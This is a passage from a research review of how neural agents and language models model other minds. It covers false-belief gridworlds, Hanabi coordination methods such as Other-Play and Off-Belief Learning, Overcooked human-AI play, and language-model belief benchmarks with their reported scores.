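Another experiment largely removed this problem. The training set contained every trial without an opponent, which made all the sequences familiar, plus the trials in one condition with an opponent. When that opponent always knew where both treats were, the network did badly with opponents that were ignorant or mistaken. The rule "if there is an opponent, take the small treat" was always right in training, so nothing pushed the network towards a better one. None of these training trials depended on belief, whereas some of ToMnet's did even without swaps, because its targets still acted on their limited view. This difference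 could explain why ToMnet coped with false beliefs that were absent from its training and this network did not, although the two projects also differ in their tasks and networks.

*Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, examines which part of the Standoff task is hardest to learn. The researchers wrote a set of rules that solves the task perfectly, with separate modules for what the player and the opponent each see, believe and decide. They then replaced one module at a time with a small network and trained it only on whether the final choice was right.

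The module that detects what the player itself sees transferred almost perfectly from simple training trials to complex ones. The module that works out when the opponent's view is blocked did worst. After training on simpler trials, the whole system chose the right box in only 40 to 52 per cent of complex trials, against 20 per cent by chance. Every other rule in the system was correct, so a single missing skill caused this result.

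This result is also what we would expect from the share argument. In trials without an opponent, the opponent's view is irrelevant, and when the opponent knows everything, the right choice doesn't depend on when its view was blocked. But a lack of relevant cases can't be the whole explanation, because this module didn't fully learn even when its training included all the trials. Having the player's and opponent's modules share what they learned did not reliably help.

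### What full control of training leaves out

In a simulated world, researchers can change an agent's training while holding everything else constant, so they can trace a difference in results to that change. Rabinowitz and colleagues could remove the swaps from ToMnet's training, and Berthiaume and colleagues could halve the number of true-belief cases, which nobody could do with a child's experience. But each study compared only two settings. A stronger test would vary the share of false-belief cases in many small steps, in a world as rich as ToMnet's, and measure how performance on false beliefs changes.

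The observers in these worlds also have unusually complete information. ToMnet sees the whole board, and the player in Standoff sees every placement and swap, so, as in the Sally–Anne story, we can't tell whether an observer predicts others from the facts or from its own beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that limiting what the observer sees is an important next step. The targets are also simple, with a handful of possible goals. The opponent in Standoff follows a fixed rule and always assumes that nothing changed while it couldn't see.

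Aru and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a network is trained only to raise its score, and a narrow task often lets it do so without theory of mind, even if researchers chose the task because people would need that ability. For children, the Sally–Anne test measures an ability they acquired elsewhere, not by repeating the test thousands of times. Making the task harder doesn't remove the problem, because even Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, has statistical patterns that a network could exploit.

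They recommend open-ended worlds such as XLand, in which agents face a vast range of cooperative and competitive tasks, and more study of what networks represent internally. They don't expect theory of mind to appear there by itself, because human infants start with helpful biases, such as attention to faces and to where people are looking. Some evidence suggests that built-in knowledge helps machines too. Michelson and colleagues note that ToMnet's design transfers poorly to tests that differ from its training, while a system that combines Bayesian inference about goals with built-in knowledge of physical objects transfers well on AGENT, a benchmark about other agents' goals and actions.

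In open-ended worlds, researchers would lose some of the control that makes small worlds useful. In Standoff, they can count exactly how many training cases depend on an opponent's false belief. In a world with countless tasks and many learning agents, they would first have to decide which cases depend on a false belief.

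## Agents that take themselves as the model of others

An agent that has learned to act in a simulated world has one detailed model of behaviour, its own policy. Some researchers have designed agents to use this policy to interpret others. Other agents come to treat their partners as copies of themselves, though nobody intended it, because they trained only with such copies. Both approaches work well when the partner is similar to the agent, so cases with a different kind of partner are more informative.

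### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling. An agent watches another player move and estimates which goal would have led the agent itself to move that way. The calculation resembles Bayesian theory of mind, except that it uses the agent's own policy instead of a planner written by researchers.

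The policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state of the board, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal. To choose a move, the agent enters the inputs in these roles. To interpret the other player's last move, it swaps the two goals and enters the board as seen from the other player's position. The agent then adjusts its estimate of the other player's goal, usually ten times per step, to raise the probability that the network assigns to that move. The network's weights change only at the end of an episode, to increase the agent's reward.

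In one of three test games, two players collect coins of three colours. Each player has a secret colour, and both get the same reward, which is the square of the number of coins collected in one player's colour, plus the square of the number in the other player's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. If one player's colour is orange and the other's is cyan, a pair that collects four orange coins and three cyan ones gets 16 + 9 = 25. If one of the cyan coins had been red, the pair would get 16 + 4 − 1 = 19. Agents with Self Other-Modeling collected more coins in their partner's colour than in the third colour. Three kinds of comparison agent did not, although two of them could predict their partner's next action about half the time.

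In the second game, two players compete for scarce ingredients, and agents with Self Other-Modeling won 75 to 80 per cent of games against the comparison agents. The advantage was smaller in the third game, where one player must stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. An agent can recognise that another player is heading for a switch to help it only if it has learned to do the same, so the method doesn't start to work until the agent can play both roles. Across the three games, the agent's estimate of the other player's goal settled on the right one in about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

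These agents assume that others would pursue any given goal the way the agents themselves would, though not that others share their goals. Suppose an agent always takes the nearest coin it wants, and meets a partner who clears the board row by row. The partner wants cyan coins but walks past one because the coin's row comes later. The agent would never do this if it wanted cyan coins, so it infers that the partner wants something else.

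Raileanu and colleagues left new partners, and partners unlike the agent, for future work. The players in their games had trained together. Players' goals were hidden, but everyone could see the whole board, so the experiments did not involve false beliefs.

### Learning to read beliefs from one's own experience

ToMnet could learn to predict beliefs only because the agents it watched reported them. *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (Bianco and Ognibene, 2022) instead trains on the agent's own beliefs, which the agent can access at every step. In a gridworld like ToMnet's, with the same narrow field of view, the agent looks for a target among three distractor objects. Its planner stores its belief as a probability for each place the target might be. A separate network receives a record of the agent's movements, as an outside observer would see them, and learns to predict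 the agent's next move, target and belief. The network can then make the same predictions about other agents.

Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) call this the "like-them" assumption in a fuller version of the work, *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*. Their agent uses its own past only as training material. It doesn't run its own policy to interpret others, as an agent with Self Other-Modeling does.

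The researchers tested the network on agents unlike the one it learned from by reducing the number of simulations the observed agent's planner could run. The weakest planners in the table took up to four times as long to find the target. The figures show how often the network picked the right target out of the four objects after training on 25 maps.

| Simulations available to the observed agent | Network that also learned beliefs | Network that did not |
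|---|---|---|
| 250 (as in training) | 69.5% | 67.6% |
| 150 | 68.6% | 67.4% |
| 50 | 68.2% | 66.8% |
| 25 | 65.8% | 65.0% |

Accuracy fell by less than four points. After training on 120 maps, it fell from 71.5 to 68.5 per cent, and with the weakest planner, learning beliefs no longer helped. Bianco and colleagues also changed the observed agents' speed. Slowing the agents made them harder to predict, but speeding them up made little difference. The team concludes that similarity between the observer and the observed agent matters less than researchers had thought.

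However, the observed agents were just weaker versions of the same planner, with the same task and field of view. Nothing moved during a search, so they were uncertain but not mistaken about the target. Also, the scores measure how well the network predicted the target, which it could do well while misjudging the agents' beliefs.

An agent's own experience may also lack the cases it needs to model others. In the Standoff feeding contest, the wall blocks only the opponent's view, so the player never has the experience of missing something. Michelson and colleagues tried to correct this by hiding random steps from the player during training. This improved the part of the system that tracks which treats an agent has seen, but did not reliably help the other parts handle new kinds of trial.

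### How partners who train together develop private conventions

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners or opponents. Researchers often study its effects in Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. The team tries to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint, which identifies all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card.

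Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, distinguish what a hint literally reveals from what a convention adds. If a partner points out a green card, its owner learns that the card is green. If the two players have a convention of naming a colour only when the card is playable, its owner also learns that it is safe to play. To get this extra information, she reasons from her partner's move back to what her partner can see:

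P(my cards | history) ∝ P(my cards) × P(what I observed | my cards) × P(my partner's moves | what my partner saw)

The last factor requires a model of how the partner chooses moves. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so the agent's own policy is a perfect model. Suppose 30 per cent of green cards are playable at this point in the game. If a copy that follows the convention hints at a green card, the agent can be certain that the card is playable. But a stranger may give the same hint only so that the agent will keep the card. In that case, an agent that reads the hint in its usual way and plays the card will lose a life seven times out of ten.

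These conventions begin by accident. Early in training, an agent may happen to give one hint slightly more often in a certain situation. Its partner adapts, which makes the hint more useful, so the agent gives it more often. Another training run starts from different accidents and ends with different conventions. In one mismatched pair, an agent named the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this to mean "play your second card".

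Each agent therefore makes an egocentric error about the code by interpreting its partner as if the partner had learned the same conventions. Self-play never penalises this error, because the partner always uses the same code. In the earlier example of the stories about Sally, a few stories in every thousand did penalise the egocentric shortcut.

### The lever game

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduced the problem to a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. The strangers share no names or positions for the levers, so they can't use these to settle on an obvious one, as two people might choose a famous landmark as a meeting place.

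A pair trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1 every time. Two agents from separate training runs may have settled on different levers, so they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the odd lever, but self-play would never lead them to it.

The odd lever earns a reward only if the other player chooses it too, so it earns nothing with a partner from ordinary self-play. Suppose that a share *p* of strangers choose it and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine levers. The odd lever then earns 0.9*p* on average, and any other lever earns (1 − *p*)/9. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.11, so the odd lever is the better choice if more than about one stranger in nine chooses it.

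Other-Play changes the training so that agents find the odd lever. In each episode, the program relabels the game at random for each player, in a way that leaves the rules unchanged. The agent learns the policy π that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the total reward the pair can expect, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling. If both copies favour "lever 3", that name now refers to the same lever only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent to swap with, so both copies can always find it. The agent still trains to increase reward, but on different cases.

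In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the colours, because the rules are the same for every colour. The 2020 experiments used twelve agents for each training method. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 23.97 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. Adding Other-Play raised the score between different agents to 15.32. Training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and 22.07 with it.

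Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all their lives in 45 per cent and 85 per cent of those games respectively. The same self-play agent scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its high scores with similar agents did not carry over to games with people.

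*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes the original proof that Other-Play is optimal as informal, and restates the problem as finding the best algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels. In practice, Other-Play does nothing to prevent the rule "any colour hint means play your fifth card", because the rule is the same however the colours are shuffled. One of the trained agents used this rule. Someone also has to tell the program which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

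### Off-Belief Learning

Off-Belief Learning removes the source of the conventions, which is the inference from a partner's move to what the partner knows. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a starting policy π₀, normally one that moves at random.
2. They train a network to estimate a player's hidden cards from what the player has seen, on the assumption that π₀ made every past move.
3. They train a new policy, π₁. When it makes a move, the program also draws a possible hand from this estimate and makes the same move in an imagined game with those cards. The partner in the imagined game replies using π₁. The rewards from these moves, plus the estimated value of the resulting position, become the target for training.
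4. They can then repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀ to get a second level, and so on.

A random player's choice of hint doesn't depend on what it sees, so the last factor in the formula for a player's own cards is the same for every possible hand and cancels out, leaving only the literal content of the hint. At the first level, the agent still treats its partner as a copy of itself when it looks ahead, but no longer when it interprets the partner's past actions.

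Hu and colleagues explain why this matters with a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, with no penalty either way. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, for a penalty of 5, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob gains 10 for the pair if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. He can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

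Agents trained by self-play use the light as a code. Half use "on" to mean dog and half use it to mean cat, so pairs from different runs get 10 about half the time and −10 the other half. With Off-Belief Learning, Bob learns nothing from the light, so he declines to guess and the pair gets 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, he will guess correctly, and they get 10 − 5 = 5. She therefore removes it, whichever training run her partner comes from.

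An older approach, k-level reasoning, also starts from a random player, but each level learns the best response to the level below. At level 1, Alice expects Bob to choose at random no matter what she shows him. Removing the barrier would then be worth (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. She interprets past actions without relying on conventions, but she can't plan anything that needs a competent partner.

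The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The human-like partner is a network that learned to imitate games from an online platform. The self-play agents used different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable to the other agents' scores.

| Training method | With itself | With another training run | With the human-like partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
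| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Without conventions, the level-1 agent scores about three points lower when it plays with itself. Higher-level agents regain these points because they can infer some things from a partner's moves. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner played sensibly and shared useful facts, as a level-1 agent would and as many strangers do. Each level requires another round of training. In the game with the cat and dog, separate runs began to differ at higher levels because small errors had built up.

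Off-Belief Learning also needs players to take turns. When they move at the same time, researchers have to impose an artificial order, which can affect the result. Ordering the moves wouldn't help much in the lever game, because the second player would assume that the first had chosen at random and would see no difference between the nine better levers. The first player could foresee this but could still expect to match only one time in nine. Other-Play does much better in that game, but worse with the human-like Hanabi partner.

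People can also work out each other's habits and form new conventions during a game. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't do this.

### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Self-play agents do badly with people even in the cooking game Overcooked, where both players can see everything. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simple version of the game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points.

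Self-play works well in competitive games such as Go because an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply does at least as well if the opponent makes a mistake. It might choose a move that guarantees it 3 points and get 7 when a human opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, it isn't safe for an agent to expect its partner to play as well as it does. It might choose a move worth 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but if the partner makes a mistake, they may both get 1, the worst possible result.

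Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained one network to imitate half of this data and a second to imitate the other half, then used the second as a stand-in for people in the tests. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match even the first imitation network. An agent trained with the first network as its partner did much better with the stand-in.

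Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained with copies of itself, another with a population of similar agents, and the third with the imitation network. The third kind scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than when the agents played with the stand-in, perhaps because real people learned to work around an inflexible partner.

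In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top pot. It waited for the person to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

To test the explanation more directly, Carroll and colleagues used each agent's policy to predict what the people in these games would do. The self-play policies predicted people's actions badly, while the imitation networks predicted them reasonably well. But a model of the person doesn't help if it is wrong. In simulation, a planner that relied on the first imitation network but played with the second got stuck in loops, and could do much worse than a planner that wrongly expected its partner to play perfectly.

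The agent that trained with the imitation network might have done better because it met more varied situations, whether or not its partner resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to see whether it would have to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchens and the partners during training. The resulting agents outperformed earlier methods when paired with imitations of people in the original five kitchens, and the study also found that they coordinated better in games with 73 real people. Some of the failure in 2019 may therefore have come from training in a single kitchen, where an agent can get by with one fixed routine.

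### How deeply to model a partner

An agent can also misjudge how far ahead its partner reasons. Suppose one cook has to fill the pot while the other fetches plates. A level-0 cook always fills the pot. A level-1 cook expects a level-0 partner and fetches plates, and a level-2 cook expects a level-1 partner and fills the pot. Two cooks at the same level always choose the same task and leave the other undone. A level-3 cook behaves like a level-1 cook, so it gains nothing from the extra reasoning.

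Results in Hanabi also depend on the partner. From level 2 to level 4, the score of Off-Belief Learning agents rose from 18.74 to 21.78 with a partner that mostly gave hints about colours, but fell from 15.99 to 14.46 with one that mostly gave hints about numbers.

The training method also matters. In 2020, Hu and his co-authors tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but their agents could not coordinate across training runs. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels together instead of one after another. Their agents became competitive with other methods, including when paired with a human-like partner, and the method did not require specifying which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

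*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* trains agents to influence what others believe about the agents' hidden roles. To do this, an agent has to estimate what an observer will conclude from its actions, which depends on what the observer can see. When all players see roughly the same things, the agent uses its own observations in place of the observer's. This avoids the errors of an extra learned model, but it treats all observers as if they had the same view. People save effort in a similar way when they assume that others share their view. In the hidden-role game Avalon, the agent may need to hide its role from enemies while revealing it to allies, so a separate network estimates each observer's view.

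Even the more detailed version assumes that observers interpret the agent's moves using the agent's own policy. This is correct in training, where all players share one policy network, but an unfamiliar player might draw different conclusions from the same moves.

### Partners missing from the list

An agent can avoid using itself as its only model of others by considering several kinds of partner, including partners that reason to different depths. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies agents that start with a list of "types", each a complete rule for choosing actions. As the agent watches its partner, it updates the probability of each type with Bayes' rule and uses these probabilities to plan its own moves.

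They prove that if the partner's type is fixed and on the list, and the agent starts by giving every type some probability, its predictions of the partner's behaviour will eventually become correct. The agent may still never learn which type the partner is, since two types can behave identically in every situation that comes up. The standard calculation can fail if the partner changes type. For example, if one type always does A and another always does B, the agent rules out both once it has seen the partner do A and B.

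When the true type is missing, the agent can become confident in the wrong one. Suppose it considers one type of cook who picks up an onion 90 per cent of the time and another who does so 60 per cent of the time. The real partner picks up 75 onions in 100 tries. If the agent started with equal probabilities, the odds in favour of the second type are now

(0.6/0.9)⁷⁵ × (0.4/0.1)²⁵ ≈ 70 to 1

The agent is almost 99 per cent sure of a type that is wrong, because the calculation only compares the types on the list with each other. It could notice the mistake by checking the most probable type against the record. That type should pick up about 60 onions in 100 tries, give or take 5, so the 75 in the record would be very unlikely. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic version of this check that an agent can run while it plays. They also worked out conditions under which an agent can still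 complete its task optimally even if its types are inaccurate.

Training with a varied set of partners has the same weakness if the partners differ in skill and habits but all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many more steps. One agent was trained there with a pool of self-play partners that had all learned to make onion soup because it earned more reward. A person who dislikes onions may use only tomatoes, and the agent then spoils her soup.

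Researchers have recently tried to make the list more realistic by learning from people. *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 challenge for which Dizdarević and colleagues built human-like Hanabi partners from games on a public website. Also in 2025, Bredell and colleagues gave agents extra actions based on conventions that people use. People seem to notice when a partner considers what a hint implies. In a 2019 study by Liang and colleagues, 41 per cent of people who played with an agent designed to do this thought their teammate was human, compared with 24 per cent for a simpler agent.

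## Language models answering questions about beliefs

Language models learn about others from ordinary writing, in which many characters are mistaken about something, whereas the agents in grid worlds and card games had only the few situations that researchers built for them. Researchers can test a language model much as psychologists test a four-year-old, by telling it a story and asking where a character will look for something. However, the story may already have been in the model's training data.

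### The early dispute

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that large language models passed false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in them without anybody intending it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. For the version Kosinski published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks so that models could not answer from memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

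Tomer Ullman (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to such stories could reverse the results. In the usual story, a person reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn, can't see inside, and so thinks the bag contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered "chocolate". According to a later forum post, *A T-o-M test*, so did GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, while Claude 3 Opus answered "popcorn".

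The models attributed a false belief to someone who had no reason to hold one, probably because stories about mislabelled bags nearly always end that way. The error is not egocentric, because the story states that the bag contains popcorn, and a model that predicted from its own knowledge would have been right. A model that answers "popcorn" may therefore only be reporting what is in the bag. Only correct answers to both the opaque and the transparent version show that a model's answer depends on what the character can see.

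Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* to find where models went wrong. They concluded that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. Stating this explicitly removed many of the errors, so the models often lacked a piece of common sense about seeing rather than an idea of belief, though a program needs both to predict people.

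Ullman also argued that a few clear failures should count for more than a high average. An average depends on which stories the tester included. A model that passes 95 familiar stories and fails five altered ones scores 95 per cent, even though only those five distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that completes a familiar plot. Averages over training cases have the same problem, because false beliefs are rare there and hardly affect the total score.

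In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on many established tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs and better on irony and other non-literal language. Critics replied that its training data had probably included the tests. Keller and Eisenmann report that another team wrote new questions, and GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. A third team found that models passed the standard second-order version of the Sally–Anne story but did not always pass reworded versions.

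Melanie Sclar and other researchers designed ExploreToM to counter memorisation. The program generates new stories and searches for ones that models get wrong. These stories are hard for the models that existed at the time, but a model that trains on thousands of them might still find an easy rule for answering.

### What predicting the next word can teach

Companies rarely say what data they train their models on, so a good score from GPT-4 is hard to interpret. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, instead tested 41 models that anyone can download. They used 192 short passages, all versions of 12 stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In half the passages, the first character sees the move. Each passage stops just before the name of a container, as in "John thinks the book is in the".

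The researchers didn't ask the models anything. They compared the probability that each model gave to the original container with the probability it gave to the new one, using the log odds:

log odds = ln [*p*(original) / *p*(new)]

If a model gives "box", the original container, a probability of 0.3 and "basket" a probability of 0.1, the log odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. A positive value means that the model gives a higher probability to John believing the object is in the original container, which is correct only if he missed the move.

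In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds depended reliably on whether John had seen the move. The best models chose the right container in 74.5 per cent of passages, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people who each completed one passage. The 41 models averaged 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Once Trott and colleagues had allowed for size, neither the amount of training text nor later training to follow instructions made a clear difference.

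Both people and models also favoured the original container more when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or false, so a model could learn this from text alone. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the models' range. By contrast, whether John saw the move affected people more than it affected any of the models. Learning to predict words therefore seems enough to explain how people respond to the verb, but not how well they keep track of what John saw.

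The verb's effect could also distort a badly designed test. If every story involved a false belief and every question used "thinks", a model could score well just by associating the word with outdated information. The passages in which John sees the move prevent this, because the same association then produces wrong answers.

None of the 41 models was among the strongest commercial systems, and in the main experiment they had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The results show what models of moderate size learn about belief from text, but they are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

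### Where current models stand

The more recent models in *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) do much better on simple stories. When asked to reason step by step, four models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba scored between 93 and 99 per cent on 400 questions from the BigToM test, half about false beliefs and half about true ones.

Language models were less accurate on questions about nested beliefs. Hi-ToM is a set of template-based stories in which characters enter and leave rooms, move objects and sometimes tell each other things. Its questions range from where an object really is to fourth-order beliefs, and each has 15 possible answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 80 questions per order. The last column gives the overall score with the RecToM method.

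| Model | Facts | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Overall | Overall with RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 88.8 | 60.0 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100 | 93.8 | 65.0 | 62.5 | 58.8 | 76.0 | 99.5 |

RecToM does not change the model. It makes the model work out each character's version of the story in turn. Take the question of where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, in the version where Sally secretly watches through the keyhole:

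1. The model turns the story into a list of events, and the program records the state of the world after each one.
2. The model works out which of these Anne could observe. Where she could observe nothing, the program carries her previous belief forward. Anne doesn't know that Sally is at the keyhole, so her version of the story leaves this out.
3. The model then treats Anne's version as if it were the real world and works out Sally's version within it. There Sally misses the move, so the marble stays in the basket.
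4. The question has become a simple one about where the marble is at the end of this last version.

When Lei and colleagues kept the nested versions but removed the running record of the world, GPT-5.4 still scored 93 per cent. Most of its improvement therefore came from building one character's view inside another's. The models can evidently carry out the individual steps, but they don't reliably combine them when told only to reason step by step. On Hi-ToM, the method increased the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) GPT-5.4 needed per question from 600 to about 6,600. The researchers also relied on the test's own rules about who can observe what, which nobody supplies in ordinary life.

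In FANToM, a test based on conversations that people join and leave, the same models scored from 69 to 88 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and from 86 to 98 per cent with RecToM. Some of the remaining mistakes were egocentric. When someone arrived for the end of a conversation, the model sometimes answered as if that person knew everything the model had read from earlier in the conversation.

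Smaller and cheaper models do worse, and their scores vary greatly between tests. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 11,117 questions from nine tests. Five were decision models, which return one of the offered answers and a probability for each instead of writing text. GPT-5.6 Luna, an ordinary language model, scored 85 per cent on BigToM, 72 on FANToM, 65 on Hi-ToM and 58 on OpenToM, a set of longer stories about characters who move each other's belongings. Its average over all nine tests was 70.9 per cent, slightly below that of a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so such an average is a poor measure of a model's general capability.

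A model's confidence is no better as a general guide. The best of the decision models, Jev, was at least 90 per cent confident in about 47 per cent of its answers on two of the tests. Of these confident answers, 1.8 per cent were wrong on one test and 34.9 per cent on the other. In another experiment, Chung and colleagues took 249 questions that Jev had answered correctly and put a reason next to each possible answer. Jev got 99 per cent right when each reason supported the answer beside it. When they swapped the reasons, so that the argument for the right answer was next to a wrong one, Jev got 25 per cent right. It seems to have picked whichever answer had the better argument beside it, even when that argument supported a different answer.

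### The curse of knowledge in language models

Most tests record only whether an answer is right, so they can miss a slight bias towards what the model itself knows. Birch and Bloom found such a bias in people by asking them how likely Vicki, a character in a story, was to look first for her violin in each of four containers.

In the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Nutchanon Yongsatianchot repeats this experiment with three OpenAI models. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the blue container, where the character had left her violin, regardless of what information it had about the violin's real location. It showed no curse of knowledge at any of three settings for how long it should reason.

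The two older models made different mistakes from people. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35 per cent and spread the rest over the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin could be. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 per cent when it wasn't told the violin's new location and about 77 per cent when it was. Being told the location made it less egocentric, whereas knowing the location makes people more egocentric. Some of GPT-4o's other errors came from assuming that the character would return to the old position, where a different container now stood.

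Yongsatianchot points out that a model without human biases may be worse at anticipating people who have them. When asked how the average participant would answer, GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85 per cent for the blue container, but participants had actually given it 59 to 71 per cent. In 46 to 62 per cent of these attempts, its reasoning mentioned research findings, usually from simpler experiments with two containers. A model that can draw on this research may recognise a false-belief test, so its perfect answers don't show that it would avoid the curse of knowledge elsewhere.

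The curse of knowledge is easy to find in role-play. A computer game may use a language model to speak for a character, and the model's input often includes things the character can't know. In an example from Zhang (2026), *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A character who knows no Spanish overhears them. When a companion asks what they said, the character replies that they mentioned a mirror and a warehouse.

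To rule out lucky guesses, Zhang wrote two versions of each of 480 scenes, identical except for the hidden fact. The leak is the share of replies that mention the fact from their own version, minus the share that mention the fact from the other version. A character who guesses mentions both facts equally often and scores zero. Across 11 open models, the leak was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear.

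When asked directly whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87 per cent of scenes. Even in the scenes where a model answered this correctly, the leak was 68 points. The models resembled the adults in the Director Task, who could say what the director knew but still reached for an object she couldn't see.

The commercial models GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost never revealed the secret, leaking at most one point in the main tests, and they almost always repeated what their characters *had* heard and understood. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked 26 points when the scene only listed the languages the character knew, but 3 points when it reasoned for longer. Results could also depend on trivial details. The open model Gemma 4 31B leaked nothing about unheard speech in one format, but 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout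 of the scene description.

Zhang suggests that the cause is the text the models were trained on. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and describe things that the characters fail to notice, so continuing a scene with full knowledge of it is a familiar task. In support of this, models leaked nearly as much when asked to take the role of the scene's author and write the character's line. The most reliable remedy was to have the program give the model only what the character could perceive, which reduced the leak to zero.

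### Training a model on the tests

If ordinary text does not teach a model to track beliefs reliably, developers could train it on belief questions directly. The questions have known answers, so a program can check the model's answers and reward the correct ones. The model attempts each question several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely.

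Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion adjustable numbers. They trained separate copies on Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM and every combination of them, with 900 examples from each set. They kept OpenToM for testing only, along with some FANToM questions that ask for a list of everyone who knows a certain fact instead of a choice between two answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some copies.

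| Trained on | Hi-ToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM (not used in training) | FANToM lists (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4 | 27.0 | 57.5 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9 | 18.5 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 41.7 | 91.5 | 54.4 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
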